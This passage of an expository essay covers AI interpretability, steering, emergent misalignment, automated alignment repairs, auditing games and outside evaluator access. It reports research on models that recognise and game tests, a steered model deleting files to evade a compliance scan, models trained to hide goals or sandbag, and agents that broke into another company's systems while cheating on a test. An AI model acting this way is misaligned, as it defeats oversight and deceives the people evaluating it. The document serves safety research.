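People can steer a trait without knowing how the network produces it, but this is also the method's weakness, because the direction, like a probe, can capture anything else that differs between the two sets of text. If the sycophantic examples are also longer and more cheerful, the direction will include length and cheerfulness, and subtracting it may make the model curt.

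### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

The blackmail scenario described earlier was only one situation, but Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the same model, describes an experiment with 100 invented scenarios. Each gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, and more than 80 per cent of the time it remarked on being tested.

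The researchers then steered the model away from directions they associated with testing. They found some of these by contrasting pairs of statements, such as one saying that the assistant is being tested and another saying that it is talking to a user. Others, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content", came from a sparse autoencoder. Steering away from each direction made the model mention tests less often. Steering away from some also made it misbehave, though for most of these it did so in no more than 5 of the 100 scenarios.

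| Test | Runs in which unsteered Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered | Misbehaviour of the older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0 | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0 | At most a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given |

Any strong disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also steered along ten random directions from the autoencoder, at the same strength. The model didn't misbehave in any of those runs. This is good evidence that the autoencoder's testing directions had a specific effect, but weaker evidence for the directions from contrasting statements, because the researchers did not set those to the same length.

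Steering also had side effects. Weak steering had no noticeable effect and strong steering made the model incoherent, so the researchers chose the strength by trial and error and left out garbled transcripts. In one scenario, a company was about to run a compliance scan that could expose the model's own misconduct. The unsteered model refused to delete the incriminating files, but the steered model did its routine tasks and then deleted them, without any of the reasoning that usually comes before such an act. Anthropic suggests that steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes whatever actions are available, or may simply have impaired its reasoning.

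In longer simulated conversations, Anthropic suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" direction and gave the model user data marked "do not use". The model trained a classifier on the data while stating that this broke the rules, so it hadn't just misunderstood the instruction.

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that it had also improved in other ways, since even the most effective steering left it behaving no worse than Sonnet 4. The conclusion seems fair, but the researchers say they don't understand the mechanism. Recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, in which case another reminder might work as well. Or the steering directions might represent good conduct as well as awareness of tests, in which case we would learn much less from the experiment about what the model does when it thinks a situation is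 real. The researchers think the second explanation is less likely, because neither the paired statements nor the autoencoder's labels refer to good or bad behaviour.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.6. According to passages quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, steering modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic says the model may wonder about tests simply as part of spotting people who want to misuse it, in which case it would also do so in real use. Steering reduced the model's written remarks about being tested much more than its unwritten awareness of it. Such unwritten awareness appears to be common. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's activations found signs of it in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

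### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether knowing where a network stores something makes the network easier to change. They used simple facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

They located facts by causal tracing. A model asked which city the Space Needle is in might give "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. They then run the noisy version again, but copy in the activations from the original run at one position and a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations carried information about the fact.

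To change facts, they used ROME, an existing method that makes a small, calculated change to one table of weights in one layer. An edit might make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. A good edit also has to work when somebody rephrases the question and leave similar facts unchanged.

ROME's inventors used causal tracing to decide which layers to edit. Hase and colleagues found, across 652 facts, that edits did not work better in the layers where tracing had located the fact. In layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between the tracing results and the success of edits was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

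Hase and colleagues' finding would be much less convincing if it rested on ROME alone. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation.

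They suggest this happens because many layers could store a fact and some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They admit that this is puzzling, since swapping whole layers badly damages a network. They still see value in tracing, which shows where information is during a run, though that turns out to be a different question from where to intervene.

These experiments used short English prompts and models that are now old and small. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested the same question on two models, LLaDA and Dream, that write by filling in blanked-out words instead of going from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers where tracing had the strongest effect were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well across a much wider range of layers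 than tracing picked out. The LLaDA figure compares averages across layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps with editing that fact, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Most research on editing deals with facts because they are easy to define and test. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether the patterns found for facts apply to other things a network learns. Alignment is mostly about those other things. A tendency to deceive, for example, can't be reduced to a single sentence to correct, and nobody can list every situation where the correction should hold.

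### A narrow change with broad effects

Training constrains a network only on the training examples. The two exclusive-or networks compared earlier both have zero error on the four standard inputs, but they give different outputs on others. Their gradients on the standard inputs are therefore zero, so further training on those inputs would not remove the difference. Large models usually do much better on new inputs, but what they carry over from training may not be what the developers intended.

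In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the model GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Its answers included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick cash, and calls to wipe out humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. When they changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the effect went away, so the code alone was evidently not the cause.

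Other researchers have produced the same effect with many kinds of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. The models answered 168 questions on other subjects eight times each, and 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of their answers, respectively, were misaligned.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that the original model can already represent a malicious character, and fine-tuning strengthens that representation. Several groups have found supporting evidence in the form of directions in the activations that can be used to steer the model towards or away from misalignment. Another explanation focuses on the intent that the examples imply, which fits the result with the security class. A third focuses on the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that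 the evidence for each account comes from different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them properly against one another.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the fine-tuning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. They found no strong example of this, but they did find that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. If that holds up, developers might be able to identify risky questions in advance without settling which explanation is right.

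The size of the effect varies a great deal. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. Their score is the rise in a behaviour as a share of the largest rise possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 70 per cent after, the shift is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts barely shifted, so the bad answers caused the shift.

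Some of these figures are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect reduced ability. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may not have reached much of it. The researchers trained each combination only once.

They compared their scores with results on the eight questions that most studies have taken from Betley and colleagues. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer who used only the eight questions could easily have concluded that fine-tuning on insecure code had done no harm.

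Repairs can mislead in the same way. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jan Dubiński and others in which common repairs hid the misalignment instead of removing it. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues.

### Repairing failures that have a test

Emergent misalignment shows how badly people can predict the effects of training, but they may still be able to repair a failure once they have measured it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports that AI agents could do much of this work. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time in a small open model with between 2 and 7 billion weights. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, saw the scores and tried again. Five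 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

The researchers measured each failure with three to five public tests. For each test, they calculated how far training had closed the gap between the original score and a perfect score of 1, so going from 0.4 to 0.7 would count as 0.5. They combined these results using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. Results of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of about 0.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

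| Failure | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking) | 96% |
| Deception under pressure | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Giving in to disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Violating privacy | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
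| Sycophancy | 26% |

For each failure, the best methods also improved the models' scores on a test that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to larger models and mostly persisted when another AI system questioned the models over several turns. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely taught the models to pass particular tests. The variety of tests seems to have mattered, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents worked on just one test.

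Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't see results and revise it, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Still, the result shows how useful retraining is when it is fast and takes little compute, since the agents could learn from failed attempts without explaining why those attempts had failed.

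The agents did use some understanding of the model's internals. To counter jailbreaks, they combined ordinary safety training with edits to a direction in the activations that earlier interpretability researchers had linked to refusing requests. But for most failures, they retrained the model on its own corrected answers or on pairs of better and worse answers.

The researchers also tried the approach on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Using some 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that score, and the audit covered only the ten failures, while the released model's training had to deal with many others.

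Somebody had already identified all ten failures and built a way to measure each one. The extra tests that the agents never saw measured the same failures, so they couldn't detect any new failure the training had caused. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the repairs last through long further training on other tasks. They acknowledge these limits, and warn that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is unknown or too rare for anyone to have built a test. Emergent misalignment, for example, was unknown until somebody asked a model trained on insecure code about something other than code.

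One proposal is to train a forecaster to predict which failures a new model is likely to have, based on how it was built and what went wrong in earlier versions. Another is to build software that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. The second looks easier, but it can begin only after someone has noticed the failure.

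## What outside examiners gain from access, and who is given it

Almost no one outside the company that makes a commercial model such as Claude can inspect its internals. Burrell attributed this kind of opacity to secrecy, and a company can end it at any time by giving outsiders access. What outsiders should ask to see is less obvious, since they may learn no more from a file of weights than the company does.

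### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what it lets an examiner do, mostly using terms from software testing. With "black-box" access, she can only send inputs to the system and study the outputs. "White-box" access gives her the weights, activations and gradients, and lets her train the model further. "Grey-box" access is anything in between. The paper adds its own category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how a company built and uses the model.

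| Access | What the examiner has | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Outputs for inputs of her choice | Standard tests, hand-written attacks, search by trial and error |
| Partial ("grey-box") | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| Full ("white-box") | Weights, activations, gradients, further training | Attacks guided by gradients, interpretability, training that brings out dormant abilities |
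| Development records ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, documentation, results of the company's own tests | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision, designing better-aimed tests |

An examiner can have the development records without the weights, or the other way round. People who download an open model usually get the weights but not the training data.

Casper and colleagues point out that someone who can only query a system can't study its parts separately. Many companies add filters that block certain requests to a model or replies from it. If an examiner asks for a recipe for nerve gas and gets a refusal, she can't tell whether the model refused or a filter stepped in. The difference matters if somebody steals the weights, because the thief would run the model without the filter. Turning the filters off for the examiner would quickly show her which it was, and she wouldn't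 need access to the weights.

Other problems are hard to find from outside because there are so many possible inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains two specific words in a specific order. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10 billion such pairs, and trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take nearly four months. An examiner with access to gradients can estimate which word changes would most increase the chance of the bad output, and try those first. This can fail if neither word has any effect without the other, but it is usually much better than guessing.

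Full access also lets an examiner train the model further. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions may still be able to answer them, and a little extra training can make it do so. Anyone who later steals or downloads the weights could do the same training, so an examiner who sees only the refusals misses this risk.

Cen and Alur argue that the minimum acceptable access is the ability to query the model. If a model gives a discriminatory answer, an auditor can see that the model produced it without a theory of its activations, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. A test based on queries also works unchanged when the company redesigns the model, and it costs less to run. They accept that queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so an auditor will often need more information. But they think access to the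 whole training process is often unnecessary.

Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving outside examiners wider access. It can expose trade secrets and create security and privacy risks. Auditors also have limited money and expertise, which they might waste on model internals they can't interpret.

Casper and colleagues argue that a company can address the security risk by letting an examiner run any calculation she likes on a model without being able to copy the weights, having her work in a secure room, and holding her to a contract. These measures seem adequate against theft. They protect trade secrets less well, because an examiner who has learned how a company trains its models can't unlearn it, and they don't address the shortage of money and skill.

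The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both hold that queries are sometimes not enough. They differ mostly on how much more an examiner is likely to find with access beyond queries, and researchers can measure that.

### Looking for planted secrets

Researchers use auditing games to measure what examiners gain from access. One team gives a model a hidden trait, and others with differing access try to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the aim of exploiting the way its training was scored, and trained it to conceal that aim. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the aim. The result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to show which tools led to the success, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test.

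Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the exercise as often as the researchers like. They gave each copy of the open model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours. One copy favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

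The researchers implanted each behaviour by training some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that tests had found it. At first many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method used examples of evasive replies, and the tougher one also penalised confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of preventing confession make 56 models.

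The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Three tricks that need only queries did much better:

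- Making the model continue raw text, with none of the formatting that marks a conversation, raised success to 58.0 per cent.
- Making it write the user's next message instead of its own reply raised success to 53.2 per cent.
- Writing the first few words of its reply, so that it had to carry on from there, raised success to 51.6 per cent.

All three techniques depended on a second AI model that wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the results. Without that model, they did no better than chat. When the agent had to use the raw-text tool on its own, it didn't try the tool at all in two thirds of the runs.

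The researchers also tested five tools that use the network's internals, including a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, and a model trained to describe activations in words. None did as well overall as the three tricks, and whether they helped at all depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How researchers implanted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of adding an internal tool to chat |
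|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents | Tougher | Success falls by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Tougher | Success falls by 3.8 percentage points |

Extra information can make an investigator worse. The clearest case was steering the target towards honesty, which cut the agent's success rate to 22.3 per cent. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those.

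Internal tools sometimes found what chat missed. One model expressed scepticism of AI regulation, but only when somebody brought up specific legislation. In the version that was easiest to audit, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. The sparse autoencoder showed activity related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. With the tool that describes activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But with two of the query-only methods, it succeeded in 15 runs each.

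In another case, the autoencoder flagged a concept related to the format of programming-competition problems. This was a strong clue, because the model's hidden behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers to the tests. The agent received this clue but kept asking general questions about coding. Some of its failures with query-only tools were similar. In one, it read summaries of conversations in which a model became increasingly enthusiastic, which was the hidden behaviour, but mistook this for flattery.

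So the experiment measured what one agent could do with each tool, which may be well short of what the tool offers. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between finding evidence and using it may narrow as agents improve. The scoring was also generous. The agent had ten guesses, so it didn't have to settle on one, and every model had something hidden in it, so the agent could suspect all of them without being wrong. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a contest that did include harmless models, investigators could not reliably tell them from models trained to underperform on tests, whichever kind of access the investigators used.

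*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of tool on narrower secrets. One model gave hints about a secret word that it never said. Another obeyed a coded instruction in its prompt. A third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender. The researchers trained each model to keep its secret when asked directly, then had a smaller language model guess the secret.

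Again, the best methods needed only queries. When the researchers started the model's reply for it, or had it write the user's side of the conversation, they uncovered the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time. Reading the activations also helped with both, but less. Nearly every method failed to uncover the secret word when the questions were direct, but the query-only methods worked noticeably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

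Cywiński and colleagues explain why the internal methods lagged. A model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret, and then its activations contain nothing to read. The secret can be readable while the model is using it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) reports on a model of the same kind whose secret word was "smile". As the model wrote its hints, the probability of "smile" rose sharply in layers 30 to 37, though the word never appeared in the output. An examiner with access to a model's internals therefore still has to think about what to ask.

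A chat window isn't enough for outside examiners, because a customer of a commercial model generally can't remove the conversation format or have the model write the user's messages. Both techniques need only queries, but the company has to permit them. It could do so without revealing any weights, so they are perhaps the easiest improvement in access for it to grant.

### Planted traits and natural ones

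The companies' own models may have undesirable traits that no one planted, and there is reason to expect these to be harder to find than the planted ones in these experiments. Narrow extra training changes only a small part of what a model represents, and the change can stand out. Julian Minder and colleagues showed this in 2025 by comparing a model's activations before and after such training. Their method identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than asking the model questions did. But it needs both versions of the model, and an outsider usually sees only the finished one.

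Cywiński and colleagues found the same effect by accident. For the first draft of their paper, they trained the secret-word and gender models only on material related to their secrets. This biased the activations so strongly towards the secret that reading them worked unrealistically well for the secret word. They then mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. A trait that develops over months of varied training would presumably be even more diffuse.

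Planted traits can also be harder to find, because the researchers trained these models to withstand questioning. A trait that arises by accident may have no such defence. Ordinary users can notice flattery without help, and the *AuditBench* agent found it reliably just by chatting. An accidental trait is more worrying if the model has also learned to hide it, for instance because training rewarded hiding it from the graders.

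In *AuditBench*, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the models that were easiest to audit and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, averaged over all the tools. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. Nobody knows which group a commercial model resembles, so none of these success rates can be applied to one.

Neither experiment gave the investigator the training data. In *AuditBench*, providing the data would have defeated the purpose of the test, since half of the 6,000 conversations used to implant a behaviour demonstrated it openly. A commercial model's training data are far too large to read through. But someone who knew which behaviour a company had rewarded, and when, would have a much better idea of what to look for.

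### Who has access in late 2026

Anyone can download an open model such as Llama and do everything described so far with it, which is why researchers ran both experiments on open models. For the leading commercial models, one route to access is the EU's AI Act. It allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, itself or through independent experts, if the company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if the model may pose serious risks on a wide scale. The Commission may request access through a query interface or other technical means, including source code. That wording looks broad enough to cover weights, though it doesn't mention them. These powers took effect in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice also calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models, with some exceptions.

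Most of the access outsiders have is voluntary, and much of it has gone to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR has also seen development records for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions a report with five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

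Then, in the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR investigated with another research group, Redwood Research. METR's *Featured Research* lists the result, dated 26 August, as a brief independent investigation of the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration". An outsider could not have studied any of these by questioning a released model, because the evidence was in records of what particular agents had done and written. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that, for such cases, METR proposes examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

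Apollo Research tests models for deception. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of the model could not have caught the problem in this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, they may depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every use, which examiners cannot learn from the weights.

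In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The companies were slow to agree on terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, both had wanted significant control over what the evaluators published because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic employees may talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The METR staff have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or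 details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is alone in the top of Anthropic's three tiers. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

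The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came three weeks later and considers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know that they are taking a good deal on trust.

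METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. In this case outsiders had almost as much access as insiders, but both had difficulty interpreting what they saw.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Access described so far |
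|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them | Six people for four months, with selected models, earlier versions, training data and test results |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by reward, and the monitoring of models | Queries to versions saved during the run, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
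| Goodfire | Training runs | Analysis of models' internals |

Most of this access is to development records and earlier versions of models. Only Goodfire's assignment centres on reading the inside of a network, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That allocation looks reasonable, because internal tools were not the most productive in the auditing experiments. Earlier versions may be especially useful, because they allow before-and-after comparisons like the one Minder and colleagues made.

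The main complaint is that assessors have too little access to people and documents. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access". Under the terms Apollo has described, its staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. She says employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

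This is a serious limit, because an examiner can request only what she already suspects exists. Hearing colleagues mention things in passing is an easy remedy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and say how it weakens the conclusions. Casper and colleagues called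 for similar disclosure in 2024, arguing that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had.

All these companies choose their own examiners and can end the arrangement. Cen and Alur distinguish between external auditors, whom a company hires, and third-party auditors, whom it doesn't. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is external because Anthropic pays for its work. The two companies also already run a joint business group. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it access and free use of their models. It still depends on their goodwill for that access, whereas a regulator with legal powers would not.

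### When the sealed thing is ordinary code

Secrecy about software is an old problem, and disclosure largely solves it. Suppose a driver fails a breath test at the legal limit of 0.08, and a court orders the manufacturer to hand over the device's source code. The device took four readings, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.10. Their average is 0.07, so the driver should have passed.

An expert reads the program and finds that it averages the first two readings, then averages that result with the third, then averages the new result with the fourth. The last reading therefore counts for half of the final average, and the device reports 0.08. Once the expert points to the faulty line, the manufacturer can hardly dispute it. The expert can also work out every other case in which the device goes wrong, and a programmer can correct the code in a few minutes. Very large programs take longer to read, and faults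 in them may go unnoticed for years, but programmers wrote them in a form that other people could follow.

Now suppose the device uses a large trained network to turn its sensor signals into a result. Source code would be little help, because it contains only the network's layout and the steps of the arithmetic. While lobbying the EU in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is partly true for a network, but the limits of source code suggest that the court should ask for the weights and training records as well.

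With those, the expert is far better off than the driver. She can run the network on thousands of sets of readings, put the same four readings in a different order, and see the result change. She might well catch this fault, but she would have to think of changing the order. The expert who read the source code didn't need to suspect the order, because the mistake was written in the code.

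## How networks compare with human brains

If a police officer had judged the driver's sobriety by eye, the expert would have had much less to examine. She could ask the officer for his reasons, but she couldn't inspect his brain or have him judge the same driver again with one detail changed. Courts accept such testimony anyway, because people understand one another fairly well without inspecting each other's brains. Researchers can inspect a network and rerun it with one detail changed, but they generally don't understand it as well as people understand one another.

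In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, lists reasons his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's. A researcher can record the activity of every unit in a network on as many inputs as she likes. She knows all the connections and their strengths, can change any unit precisely, and can study exactly the same network as her colleagues. Neuroscience has made a lot of progress since 2021, but neuroscientists still have far less access to brains than this.

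### Recording every neuron

Neuroscientists have two main ways to record many neurons at once. One is to insert thin probes that detect spikes, the electrical pulses with which most neurons signal. Probes time each spike to the millisecond but record a few thousand neurons at most. The other is to genetically modify an animal so that its neurons glow when active, and film them through a microscope. This records many more neurons, but usually at only 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes in many of them.

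*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reported that nobody had yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling individual neurons apart.

| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Wiring mapped down to single connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About 150 | Whole nervous system, in several worms |
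| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing still under correction |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, plus the nerve cord in one male |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 100 from one probe | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

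The mouse record was made at only two pictures a second. Light scatters in brain tissue, so these microscopes can't distinguish cells more than about 1.5 millimetres down, which leaves most of the mouse's brain out of reach. The human figure comes from probes that surgeons inserted for 10 to 20 minutes during brain operations. A hundred neurons out of 86 billion is about one in 860 million.

Brain experiments can also test only a limited number of inputs. In one of the best zebrafish experiments, researchers filmed over 70,000 neurons in a single fish for about two hours. Someone with a network's weights can record every unit on millions of inputs, without noise or fatigue, and can study the same unchanged units a year later.

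A researcher can also start with a unit and search for the input that activates it most strongly. Olah describes doing this by starting with a picture of random noise and using the gradient to adjust it. If a complete dog's head appears, the unit responds to more than ears. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by training a network to imitate a neuron and then optimising pictures for the imitation, but some of what appears in those pictures may affect only the imitation, not the neuron.

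One item on the list holds less well for recent language models. Image networks reuse the same weights at every position in a picture, so the early layers of the network Olah studied had only about 1,000 distinct units, few enough for people to examine each one. Llama 3.3 70B has about 2.3 million hidden units, and many of them probably have no single meaning because of superposition.

### Mapping the wiring

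To map a brain's wiring, researchers have to work on dead tissue. They cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron through the stack. People then correct the software's mistakes. Correcting the map of a fruit fly's brain, which has over 50 million synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), took about 33 person-years.

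Mammal brains are much harder to map. The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had checked the output fibres of only about 1,700 neurons. In the human sample, the software found around 16,000 cells, and the first release included 104 of them that people had checked. The images of that sample take up 1.4 petabytes, which is 700 times the 2 terabytes needed to store a network with a trillion weights at two bytes each.

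Unlike any brain map, the network's file also records how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. As Olah points out, a map of which neurons connect to which leaves out both.

### What the worm's wiring left out

In 1986, after some 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published the wiring of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They traced the neurons by hand on printed photographs with coloured pens, and combined parts of several worms into one diagram. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a 2011 paper on the same wiring, cautions that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding what a nervous system does, but may not be enough.

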